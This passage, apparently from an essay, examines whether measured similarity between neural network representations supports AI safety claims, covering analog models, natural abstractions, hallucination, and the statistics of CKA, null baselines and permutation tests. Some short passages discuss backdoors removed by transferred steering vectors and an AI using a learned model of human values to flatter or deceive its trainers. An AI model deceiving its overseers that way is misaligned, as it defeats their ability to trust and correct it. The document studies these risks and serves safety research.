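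Some researchers use convergence to bridge the gap between small models and frontier models. They cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and toy-model experiments, which they interpret as showing that features keep stable directions as models grow. But the hypothesis seems poorly suited to this purpose, because its capacity argument predicts agreement among large models, not between large and small ones. It gives less reason to expect a frontier model to match one a hundredth of its size than to expect two frontier models to match.

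The natural reply is that an analog would have the same training data as the frontier model and a closely related design, and would learn from the frontier model's outputs. In the backdoor experiment, the vectors transferred between models that had much less in common. The reply has merit, but distillation mainly makes outputs agree, and networks with different internals can produce the same outputs.

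The position paper also cites Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained a strong model on labels produced by a weak one. Their result shows that a weak model can help train a strong one, but the training did not require comparing or matching the models' activations, so it provides little evidence about whether the two represent things in the same way.

Upadhyay and colleagues also make two claims about analogs that are in tension. They argue that analogs are informative, citing compression methods that lose less than 2% of a model's capability, and that analogs are safe to publish because they will lack the frontier model's full performance. If a dangerous capability appears only in the large model, the analog will be safe to release because it lacks the capability that most needs study. Upadhyay and colleagues would answer that capabilities grow smoothly with size, so the small model should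 give some warning. But a smooth curve of average performance does not show which mechanisms produce the performance at each size.

Both maps also need data from the larger model, either its activations or its token vectors, which a closed laboratory doesn't publish. Outsiders could find a steering vector in the analog, but the laboratory would have to transfer it to the larger model and report whether it worked. The mandate could still be worth its modest cost for developing methods, but it is much weaker as a way to verify that a particular frontier model is safe.

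### Human values inside predictive models

The third argument comes from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. Wentworth uses *abstract* to mean summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. For example, if someone measures every molecule in a box of gas, collisions soon make the details useless for prediction, and only a few quantities such as energy, volume and the number of particles still help. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones.

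Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* connects this to values. People care about abstract things, not about the positions of atoms, so a machine has to share their concepts before it can share their concerns. The fullest version of the argument is in an earlier essay, Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020):

1. A system that predicts the world with limited resources has to rely on natural abstractions, because it can't keep track of every detail.
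2. "Human" is a natural abstraction, and human values are part of the information it contains, much as branching patterns are part of "tree".
3. A capable predictive model will therefore contain a simple representation of human values.
4. Researchers, or a further round of training, can locate that representation and put it to use.
5. *Conclusion:* developers can aim a system at human values without having to write those values down.

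The third premise specifies a simple representation because predictive power alone is not enough. Wentworth imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in some humans. It contains all the information about their values and could predict whatever they do, but nobody could point to the values in it. He is hopeful because real networks often represent a concept like "tree" with a single neuron or direction, without being explicitly trained to. He estimates about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems ends up with a similarly simple representation of human values.

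Wentworth is much less confident about using the representation. One route is to search the network for it directly. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of safety research, describes a version of this plan in which researchers identify the part of an AI that acts like a goal and replace it with a reference to the user's values. Wentworth warns that nobody yet knows what kind of mathematical object to look for, so researchers might find the representation and not recognise it.

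The other route is to train a second system on data about what people want, while giving it access to the first. This data is an imperfect proxy for human values. The hope is that the easiest way for the second system to predict it will be to use the first system's existing representation of those values. For this to work, the data must be good enough to pick out human values, yet too noisy for the system to learn how the data was collected and optimise for that instead. Wentworth says there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. He gives this step a 10–20% chance of working if the simple representation exists. Combined with a 70% chance that it exists, that gives 7–14%, which is consistent with his estimate of about 10% for the whole path in the short term. His long-term estimate is perhaps half that. So Wentworth thinks the path he describes will probably fail, most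 likely at the step where a shared concept has to become a goal.

Some critics object to the more basic idea that any abstraction is simply natural. Even for a gas, going from molecules to thermodynamics requires choices that the molecules don't settle, such as how coarsely to group their microscopic states, and an extra assumption about the universe's initial state. Two observers could choose differently. The reply is that some groupings predict far better than others, so any observer who wants to predict the gas will be pushed towards much the same quantities. That seems right for gases. It is harder to say what plays the role of the colliding molecules for fairness or dignity, and people from different cultures disagree about values much more than they disagree about trees, even though they live in the same physical world.

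A more moderate view, the *convergent abstraction* hypothesis, is that two learners will share concepts if they have similar data, goals and constraints, and may stop sharing them when one of these changes. Animal body shapes converge in a similar way. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but have similar shapes because both have to swim fast. Their shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like them. Almost all the evidence for natural abstractions fits this weaker hypothesis equally well.

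Image classifiers show how the difference could matter. They label apples in ordinary photographs as people do. But a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels, called an *adversarial* change, can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster with high confidence, while people still see the apple and barely notice the change. Optimising an image to maximise the classifier's apple score also produces something no person would call an apple. The classifier's concept and the human one overlap on natural images but diverge after small changes of a kind that natural images don't contain. A similarity score computed on natural photographs wouldn't reveal this.

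The same line of research also offers some comfort. In experiments led by Fort, classifiers that had to give consistent answers for one image at several resolutions became far more robust. The changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For instance, an attack turned a cloud into a mountain by drawing a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. A neural network could therefore learn human-like concepts, but training on photographs alone hadn't been enough, and someone had to think of adding the consistency constraint.

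If a model's concept of goodness is like the first kind of classifier's concept of an apple, it could match ours in every conversation and still be a poor target for a powerful system to optimise. Strong optimisation pushes towards extreme cases, where the two concepts are most likely to differ. Wentworth's defenders can say that values may be more robust than pixels, that larger models have far more data, and that nobody has to optimise a concept to its limit. These points may all be true, but agreement on ordinary inputs doesn't establish any of them.

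Even a perfect match would not show that a system is motivated by the human values it represents. It could use an accurate representation of them to predict, flatter or deceive people. A system that sets out to deceive its trainers needs a good model of what they want, so natural abstractions might provide part of what it needs. Wentworth himself names deception as the main way his path would fail, including unplanned deception, where training rewards whatever looks right to people.

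### Fewer errors with scale

The last argument appears in two short passages of "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", under the heading "Scaling may reduce hallucination and bias". A language model *hallucinates* when it states falsehoods as fact.

1. As models scale, their representations converge.
2. They converge towards an accurate model of reality.
3. A model with a more accurate picture of reality will state fewer falsehoods.
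4. *Conclusion:* hallucinations should become rarer with scale.

Huh and colleagues write that if the first two premises hold, "we may expect hallucinations to decrease with scale", provided that future training data amounts to "a sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements". They add that this may not happen. They also expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, and therefore to reflect those biases more accurately, but not to be free of them, which is a narrower claim than the heading suggests.

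In the claim about hallucination, models are supposed to converge on reality, while in the claim about bias they are supposed to converge on their data. If the data contains a widespread falsehood, the first claim predicts that a larger model will drop it, and the second suggests that the model will reproduce it. The condition about lossless data removes this conflict by assuming that data and reality agree, but text from the internet doesn't meet that condition.

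*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* helps to show how much the argument assumes. Its authors, Ramidi and Scharp, separate five claims that are easy to run together:

- Representations from different models and kinds of data share a structure.
- The shared structure is growing.
- The shared structure is accurate.
- Its accuracy is increasing.
- It represents the most fundamental level of reality.

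They defend only the first, though they think Huh and colleagues give considerable evidence that agreement is growing. The argument about hallucination depends on both agreement and accuracy growing. It doesn't depend on convergence toward fundamental reality, since a model can get the date of a battle right without representing what the world is ultimately made of.

Models can agree without being accurate, as Ramidi and Scharp's example of dragons shows. In both English and Portuguese, models place the word for dragon near the words for serpent and monster, and pictures of dragons fall near pictures of serpents too. The models share this structure even though dragons don't exist. Huh and colleagues could respond that stories about dragons are also events in the world, and that a good statistical model should cover them. But then the models agree partly on what people write and draw, which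 includes many false things, so models that agree may also share the same errors.

Objections from the philosophy of science concern what models converge toward. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and the theories don't always pass smoothly into one another. Caustics, for instance, are bright patterns that fall between ray optics and wave optics and need concepts of their own. If the world is like this at every level, there may be no single best representation for every model to approach. Observation is also never neutral. A camera records roughly the band of light that human eyes can see, at a scale that suits human purposes, so models trained on its pictures may be converging only on the human-scale world.

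More varied training data would only partly answer the objection that models are confined to a human perspective. Even a model trained on photographs, medical scans, satellite images and protein structures together would depend on instruments that people designed. A better reply is that safety arguments rarely need models to share our concepts beyond the human scale. If models share our concepts because they learned from our data, that is useful even if the concepts reflect a human perspective. But the agreement then depends on how developers train their models, and it isn't guaranteed for systems that learn mainly from simulations, scientific instruments or other AI systems.

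*Reality and Practice* takes a related position, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. It accepts the measurements of convergence and the mathematics, but points out that the mathematics concerns only relations between inputs, so it doesn't require a Platonic reality. It holds that models converge on a system of human use, which changes over time, rather than on an ideal object.

The disjunction problem is the most troublesome philosophical objection for safety because it leaves open what a representation is *about*. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a model sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. It could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "dog, or horse in bad light" and always be right. Landau and Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity scores can't be used to tell which is correct, because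 two models that both react to badly lit horses will match on either reading. The same problem applies to a feature that becomes active whenever a model lies. It might represent lying, fiction, or the presence of a character who lies, and finding it in a second model doesn't show which.

Landau and Keren don't think the problem is hopeless. They favour theories on which the content of a state depends on its function, including how later parts of the system use it. In the version they take from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, a state can acquire content through learning if it reliably helps guide successful behaviour. They therefore recommend studying what activations do in particular tasks and tracing which components of a model use them. This would also help with the question of error. If a system acts on "dog" and fails when the animal is a horse, that failure is some reason to call the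 state mistaken.

Some safety arguments don't require knowing what a representation is about. If a steering vector reliably removes a backdoor, an engineer may not care what the vector represents. But a plan to find a model's representation of human values and make it the goal of a powerful system depends entirely on what that representation is about.

### From a similarity score to a safety claim

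All four arguments use evidence that models' representations match to support a claim about what models will do. Each requires the same four steps from evidence to claim.

1. The score has to beat chance. Unrelated representations can also receive a positive score, so a number such as 0.16 or 0.6 means little until someone has computed what unrelated representations would get under the same procedure.

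2. The score has to describe enough of the representation. Linear CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, and feature-matching studies often drop features that have no clear partner. A backdoor or a representation of a particular value could sit in the part that the comparison barely counts.

3. The models have to compute with what they share. Two networks can hold the same information and use it differently, in which case a circuit found in one tells researchers little about the other. The prediction about hallucination needs this step too, because a model could represent a fact correctly and still state a falsehood.

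4. The finding has to hold on the inputs that matter for safety. Researchers usually measure similarity on ordinary photographs, captions and sentences. A safety case is more often about a rare trigger, a hostile user or a situation that the training data never contained, and image classifiers already show that agreement with people on ordinary inputs can vanish after a change too small to notice.

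## Does the score exceed what unrelated representations would give?

With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 neurons per model, two tables of independent random numbers have a linear CKA of about 0.80 and a neighbour overlap of about 0.01. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a reader who knew only that range could mistake 0.80 for strong agreement between unrelated tables. A procedure's *null baseline* is the value it gives for unrelated representations. It depends on the score, the number of inputs, the width of the models and the number of layers the researcher searched.

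### Why width raises the score

Suppose the tables $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squared entries of $Y^{\top}X$. Each entry of $Y^{\top}X$ is a sum of $n$ products of independent draws. Each product has mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected square of their sum is $n$. $Y^{\top}X$ has $d^2$ entries, so the numerator is about $nd^2$.

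The denominator is about the expected value of $\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$, since the two tables are the same size. The $d$ diagonal entries of $X^{\top}X$ are sums of squares, and each contributes $n(n+2)$. The $d(d-1)$ other entries contribute $n$ each. The total is $nd(n+d+1)$, and dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{null}}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d+1)}=\frac{d}{n+d+1}$$

For $n=1{,}024$ and $d=4{,}096$, the baseline is 4,096/5,121, or 0.80. Subtracting the column means changes the denominator to $n+d$, which still gives 0.80. If the widths differ, the baseline is the geometric mean of the two models' values. For the earlier example of 1,000 sentences and models with 2,048 and 4,096 neurons, that is 0.73. The simplest way to lower the baseline is to use more inputs. At a width of 4,096, it falls to 0.29 with 10,000 inputs and 0.04 with 100,000.

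Unrelated representations can score high on standard CKA because random vectors in thousands of dimensions have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each model's table of dot products therefore has large numbers on the diagonal, where each input's vector is multiplied by itself, and small ones everywhere else. Two such tables are similar whatever the inputs are. *Debiased CKA* omits the diagonal and corrects the remaining sums, so unrelated representations score about zero, sometimes slightly below.

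Width also inflates the score of related representations. Let $b$ be the baseline and $s$ the true CKA, the value that unlimited inputs would give. If the two models share part of an otherwise random signal, the same arithmetic gives a measured score of about $b+(1-b)s$. With $b=0.80$, a true CKA of 0.25 is measured as about 0.85, and a true CKA of 0.50 as about 0.90. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed while width grows without bound, the measured score tends to 1 whatever the true value is.

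Real activations are less extreme than this because their variance is spread unevenly. If the principal components have variances $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$, the *effective number of dimensions* is

$$r=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

It equals $d$ when all directions have the same variance, and it is only 1.2 for the two-neuron ellipse with variances 9 and 1. For normally distributed data, $r$ simply replaces $d$ in the formula for the baseline. Radwan (2026), in *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, joined the features of five image networks into vectors of 5,888 numbers and found between 60 and 300 effective dimensions, depending on the kind of image. With 1,000 inputs, that puts the baseline between 0.06 and 0.23, while counting neurons would put it at 0.85. So nobody can read the baseline off a model's width, and researchers have to measure it on the activations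 themselves. (A small $r$ lowers the baseline but lets a few directions decide the score, which the next section takes up.)

Neighbour overlap avoids the problem almost entirely. If two models are unrelated, an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model are like a random draw from the other 1,023 inputs when compared with its neighbours in the second. The expected share in common is $k/(n-1)$, here 10/1,023, regardless of the models' widths. The best image–language score that Huh and colleagues reported, 0.16, is small in absolute terms but about sixteen times this baseline.

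Width affects the baselines of the other scores differently. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the RSA baseline stayed near zero at every width, while the baseline of a similarity score built from Procrustes distance rose gradually as width increased. The baseline of the average canonical correlation peaked when the width was close to the number of inputs. The SVCCA baseline hardly changed, because SVCCA keeps only a fixed number of components before comparing representations.

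### Picking the best pair of layers

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model should match which layer of another, so researchers often compute the score for every pair and report the highest, as Huh and colleagues did. Models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 pairs, while models with 40 and 80 layers give 3,200. Even if every pair is unrelated, the highest of 3,200 chance scores will tend to exceed the highest of 288.

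If a single pair has an average chance score of $\mu$ with a typical fluctuation of $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs is at most

$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$. The bound holds even though neighbouring layers resemble each other, which in practice makes the inflation smaller. To get a sense of scale, the best of 100 independent normal draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. The effect is thus slow to grow, and it matters little for a score whose chance values barely fluctuate.

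Width and depth are a particular problem for the convergence claim because more capable models tend to be wider and deeper. Uncorrected CKA could therefore rise with capability even if the models' representations were unrelated.

### Shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues measure the baseline instead of deriving it. They use a *permutation test*, which works for any score. For two tables $X$ and $Y$, the steps are as follows.

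1. Compute the score with the rows correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that sentence 17 in model A now sits opposite, say, sentence 802 in model B, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores, the real one included, and take the 191st smallest as the threshold $\tau$. Unrelated representations exceed it at most 5% of the time.
4. Report the *calibrated score*, which is zero if the real score $s$ doesn't exceed the threshold:

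$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Shuffling removes only the correspondence between the models. Each model's own geometry, including its variances, clusters and effective number of dimensions, stays the same, so the method needs no assumption about how activations are distributed. The formula in the last step corrects for the inflation described above, so a measured CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. The test also yields a p-value, the share of the 201 scores (the real one and 200 shuffled ones) that are at least as high as the real one. It can't go below 1/201, or about 0.005.

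If the researcher searches over layers for the highest score, each shuffle has to go through the same search. The researcher applies each shuffle to all of model B's layers at once, scores every layer pair, and keeps the maximum, then compares the real maximum with the 200 maxima obtained by chance. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the best one isn't enough. In simulated models with up to 128 layers of pure noise, scores calibrated this way still rose with depth, while calibrating the maximum itself removed the rise.

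The method takes little compute. On an old consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for neighbour overlap. When applied to CKA, the method gives a result that closely matches debiased CKA, but debiasing works only for CKA and does not correct for the search over layers.

### Images and captions again

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of image and language models on 204 pairs. For each similarity score, they computed its correlation with the language model's capability across the pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score always rises with the capability ranking.

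| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (DINOv2 models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the trend in global scores comes largely from model width and depth, while the trend in neighbour overlap is real. They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with the *Aristotelian* hypothesis that models converge to shared local neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it. They found the same pattern when they replaced the images with videos, although small video models showed little alignment with any language model.

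The rerun weakened only part of the evidence for the hypothesis. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance with both CKA and neighbour overlap. CKA lost most of its trend, although linear CKA kept a correlation of 0.45. Debiased CKA, which should measure the same thing, kept none, so the size of the remaining trend depends on the version of the score. The 204 pairs also reuse the same few language models many times, which makes all these correlations less certain than the number of pairs suggests. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap, and those results barely changed in the rerun.

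The claim that models agree on *which* inputs are close, but not on *how* close, has weaker support. It rests on a version of CKA that counts only very near inputs. At its narrowest setting, raw scores were close to 1 and calibrated scores were close to 0. But at that setting almost every input counts as similar only to itself, so nearly all the off-diagonal entries in both similarity matrices are close to zero. The score can then hardly detect any agreement that exists.

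### Is it locality, or is it distance?

Neighbour overlap is a local measure that ignores the sizes of distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. If similarity remains after calibration under one measure but not the other, either difference could be the reason. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two explanations by adding local measures that depend on the sizes of distances and global measures that ignore them.

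For a global score that ignores distances, they use the minimum spanning tree. Each model has its own tree, which connects the $n$ inputs by $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common:

$$S(X,Y)=\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

Its null baseline is $2/n$, or 0.002 for 1,024 inputs, because a tree uses so few of the possible pairs. To bring distances back in, they give each shared link or shared neighbour a weight that shrinks as the two models disagree about its length:

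$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X-\log \tilde D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tilde D$ is the distance divided by a typical large distance in that model, and $\tau$ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets how sensitive the score is to disagreement.

After the same calibration, the overlap between trees was robust and generally grew with capability, as neighbour overlap did. Both weakened and their trends flattened as distances were required to match more closely. You et al. infer that the important contrast is between relations and distances, and that convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods. They found the same pattern with a different distance measure and with videos instead of images.

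There are two reasons for caution. First, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so a good part of this "global" agreement is local agreement counted again. Second, the strict settings heavily penalise even tiny disagreements. If two models disagree by 1% about a distance, the link keeps 99% of its weight at $\tau=1$, 37% at $\tau=0.01$, and practically nothing at $\tau=0.0001$. No two separately trained networks would agree that closely, so we should expect the collapse at the strict end. The gradual weakening at intermediate settings is more informative.

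Either version would support a safety argument less than the original hypothesis would. Shared neighbours or links would justify expecting two models to group similar inputs together, but not using a rotation to move a direction from one model to another, because that requires distances to agree at least roughly.

### Harder baselines than shuffling

A shuffled pairing is a very weak baseline because it represents two models with no relation at all. The alternatives that matter are usually more ordinary relations, such as a shared vocabulary or architecture. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter.

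They compared the directions through which models act on their output. For each word $t$, they looked for the direction in a hidden layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, there or later in the text. They found it by taking the word's vector $u_t$ in the output layer and carrying it back through the *Jacobian* $J_\ell$, a matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the final layer, averaged over many passages:

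$$v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t$$

One study tabulated the cosines between the directions for 1,456 words in each of 23 language models from five families, then compared the tables using debiased CKA. For models from different families, the score was 0.50 in the first layer and 0.78 in late layers.

| Comparison in late layers | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|
| Trained models | 0.78 |
| Word labels shuffled | 0.002 |
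| Output vectors $u_t$ alone, without any layers | 0.64 |
| Layers reset to random weights, output vectors kept | 0.57 |
| Trained models, word co-occurrence statistics removed | 0.72 |

The score of 0.78 is far above the shuffled-words baseline, but only 0.21 above the score for models with untrained layers. Untrained layers score so high because a Transformer adds each layer's result to what came before, so the output vectors pass through almost unchanged, and these vectors already agree across model families. Comparing against untrained layers therefore isolates what the trained layers contribute, which is the relevant measure for studying shared computation.

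The last row addresses the concern that models' representations agree only because the models were trained on similar text. Murphy and Brostow removed whatever they could predict from word co-occurrence counts in 100 million words of Wikipedia and from GloVe, an older set of word vectors built on such counts. Agreement fell only slightly. Simple word statistics are therefore an unlikely explanation, but shared training data could still be one, because large models learn far more from the web text they have in common than these counts capture.

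Murphy and Brostow trained a simple classifier on top of each of 14 DINOv2 and DINOv3 image models. Neighbour overlap with the language models, rescaled so that chance is zero, was 0.140. The shuffled baseline was 0.014, so the result would have clearly passed a permutation test. But the same image models with randomly reset layers scored 0.174, and agreement fell as the trained models got larger. In a similar result for image models that learn from captions, untrained image networks agreed with one another about as well as trained ones did, provided that both used a trained text network to supply the output vectors. In both cases, the apparent agreement came from the part that the researchers had left trained.

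Other results in the study hold up better. Nineteen image classifiers that had never been trained on text agreed with the language models at 0.245. Ordinary shuffling gave 0.013, and shuffling only within categories, which preserves coarse distinctions between groups of things, gave 0.068. In a test that didn't rely on a similarity score, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. Pushing the receiving model along a transferred direction changed its preferences among other words much as its own direction did, with a rank correlation of 0.72 in late layers. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78, and a rotation fitted on mismatched words gave about zero. Between image classifiers and language models, the transferred directions had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions.

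These results don't contradict the rerun by Gröger and colleagues, which tested whether similarity between image and text representations grows with capability. The high CKA among language models only measures how similar they are to each other. The study of Jacobians also gives only weak evidence of growth, since agreement between language models rose with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

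In a single-author preprint, Radwan claims that one global structure does survive calibration. It consists of the 16 leading principal components of the joined features of several image networks. Radwan computed these components separately on natural photographs, medical scans, satellite pictures and microscope images. Components from different kinds of image matched with a median score of 0.68, compared with 0.26 for components of the raw pixels and 0.19 for 16 random directions.

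That figure is less relevant to convergence than it appears, because each set of components comes from the same five networks. The comparison shows that the networks' main directions recur across kinds of image, but not that one network's directions match another's. A separate test compared different networks on 13,394 images, enough to keep the width effect small. Calibrated CKA was 7.4 times as high among networks trained to tell images apart as among those trained to fill in missing patches. Among six language models, all 15 pairs scored above the shuffled baseline.

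The same preprint also found limits to the shared structure. It failed the calibrated test between images and sound, and a model's closeness to it didn't predict how well the model would do on new tasks. Its effective number of dimensions was only about 3.5. If these results are right, the similarity that remains after calibration is a real but very small part of what these networks represent, and it depends on how they were trained.

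### What shuffling cannot rule out

A permutation test can reject one hypothesis, that the pairing of inputs makes no difference. Plenty of uninteresting things make it false.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that both models respond to the same simple property of the inputs. If two image networks both arrange photographs by brightness, the correct pairing scores higher than every shuffled one, even if the networks have nothing else in common. Cui and colleagues (2022) suggested regressing the similarity of the raw inputs out of each model's table before comparing the tables. This requires guessing which properties matter. Radwan's pixel comparison is a rough version of the same check, and the pixels scored somewhat above random directions.

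Text length can raise the similarity score when researchers average a model's activations over all the words of a passage, as Huh and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues both did. An average over many words varies less than an average over few. If the activations of individual words were independent, captions of 4 words would scatter four times as widely around the centre as captions of 64 words. Two language models could then agree on distances partly because both sets of averages reflect caption length. An image model never receives the caption, so length can raise its agreement with a language model only if length correlates with something in the picture, for instance if crowded scenes get longer captions. If researchers shuffled captions only among others of similar length, the baseline would include the effect of length, so length would no longer count as agreement.

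The same approach helps when the inputs come in groups. Suppose the inputs are ten crops of each of 100 photographs. Any two reasonable networks will place crops of the same photograph close together, and this counts as agreement if the inputs are shuffled freely. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantee assumes the inputs are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, and that grouped inputs need shuffles that preserve the groups.

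Similarity that is present without training is harder to remove by shuffling. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero when they fed the same random inputs through pairs of unrelated random networks, but those inputs were pure noise, with no clusters for a network to preserve. Photographs and sentences do have such structure, and a random network can preserve some of it. Finding out how much requires running the comparison on untrained versions of the models, as Murphy and Brostow did.

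All of these can make models look more alike for uninteresting reasons. Symmetry in the inputs can instead make equivalent representations look different, as *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows. Its simplest example has four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each responds most strongly to one preferred direction, and the four preferences are 90 degrees apart. If all four preferences are turned by the same angle $\varphi$, a linear readout can still recover every direction perfectly. But the dot product between the representations of two directions 90 degrees apart is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, which is zero if the preferences line up with the tested directions and one half if they fall midway between them.

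No rotation of the activations turns one of these codes into the other, so they score below the maximum on measures that ignore only rotation and scaling. On the four tested directions, linear CKA between the two extreme cases is 0.82 instead of 1. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that continued training can make such a code drift, changing a network's similarity to its earlier state but not its performance. The two codes are equivalent only for tasks in which no direction, such as "up", has a special meaning. Still, a low score, even one at the null baseline, doesn't establish that two models represent different information, so an auditor shouldn't use it to argue that a flaw found in one model is absent from another.

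## Why a few directions can decide the score

A similarity score can be far above its null baseline even when most of what two models represent is unrelated. This can happen with linear CKA because it weights directions by their variance, so a few high-variance directions can determine the score.

### Squared variances

The numerator of linear CKA is a sum over pairs of principal components, one from each model, in which the product of the two variances weights each pair's agreement:

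$$\sum_{i,j}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2$$

A component that recurs in the other model with the same variance therefore contributes $\lambda_i^2$. If one shared component has ten times the variance of another, it contributes a hundred times as much.

The formula becomes simpler if the two models have the same list of variance fractions $p_i$, some components match exactly, and the rest are unrelated. With unlimited inputs, unrelated components have no overlap, so

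$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{\text{shared}}p_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}p_i^2}$$

Suppose two models share one direction that holds 20% of the variance in each. The other 80% is spread evenly over 100 directions, 0.8% each, and these are unrelated between the models. The shared direction contributes $0.2^2=0.04$. The 100 others add $100\times0.008^2=0.0064$ to the denominator and nothing to the numerator:

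$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{0.04}{0.04+0.0064}\approx0.86$$

In the reverse case, each model has one direction that the other lacks, with 20% of the variance, and the two models share the other 100 directions exactly. CKA is then $0.0064/0.0464$, or about 0.14. Other scores rank the two cases in the opposite order.

| | One large direction shared | 100 small directions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in common | 20% | 80% |
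| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Regression $R^2$ | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average canonical correlation | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The shared direction can hold much less of the variance and still produce a high CKA if the remaining variance is spread over more directions. With 1,000 unrelated directions instead of 100, a shared direction with 5% of the variance gives a CKA of 0.73.

Calibrating against chance doesn't correct this, because the agreement on the large direction is real. The models in the example have about 22 effective dimensions, so with 1,000 inputs the null baseline would be about 0.02, and a score of 0.86 would easily pass a permutation test.

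### How much a high score leaves out

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what happens when random noise of equal variance replaces a single component $k$ of a dataset. They compared CKA with *normalized Bures similarity* (NBS), a close relative of Procrustes distance that adds up singular values without squaring them:

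$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

NBS falls by the component's fraction of the variance, while the drop in CKA depends on the square of that fraction. Five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains matched both predictions. In the running example, replacing 50 of the 100 small directions with noise would destroy 40% of the variance, lowering NBS to 0.60 but CKA only to 0.93.

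Cloos and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to maximise its CKA with the brain recordings. The noise matched the largest component early and the small ones only when the score was already high. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when CKA was close to 1, a decoder could identify which one an animal was attending to less accurately from the optimised data than from the recordings. On the same dataset, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. The optimised data didn't come from a trained network, so these results show that data can score high despite such differences, but not how often this happens with trained networks.

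Ding, Denain and Steinhardt ran a related test on a real language model, BERT, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They deleted principal components from the model's last layer, smallest first, and compared what remained with the intact layer. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds. Measured by CKA, the change became detectable only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%).

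Procrustes distance crossed the threshold when about 85% of components had been removed and the probe's accuracy was 70%. A weighted version of CCA crossed it at about 55%, with the probe at 75%. But weighted CCA can be too sensitive. When it compared two BERT models trained from different random seeds, it placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. Sensitivity to small directions doesn't help if those directions differ between training runs for no important reason.

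Deleting the largest component has a much bigger effect. *Geometric Stability* (2026) tests this on synthetic data in which the variance of the $k$-th component falls as $1/k^2$, so the first holds about 60% of the total. Removing that component lowered the data's CKA with the original from 1 to 0.273. Debiased CKA fell to 0.262, so the finite-sample correction made almost no difference.

Weighting by variance has some support. Kornblith and colleagues argue that distances between inputs, which depend mostly on the large components, are meaningful because image-processing methods such as style transfer use them successfully. They also found that the agreement between two CIFAR-10 networks with different random starting weights came mostly from the highest-variance directions. In the 64-neuron layer just before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of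 classes. A network that only sorts pictures into ten classes may need little else, so variance was probably a good guide to importance there. Kornblith and colleagues left open whether other weightings would suit other settings better.

### When one input decides

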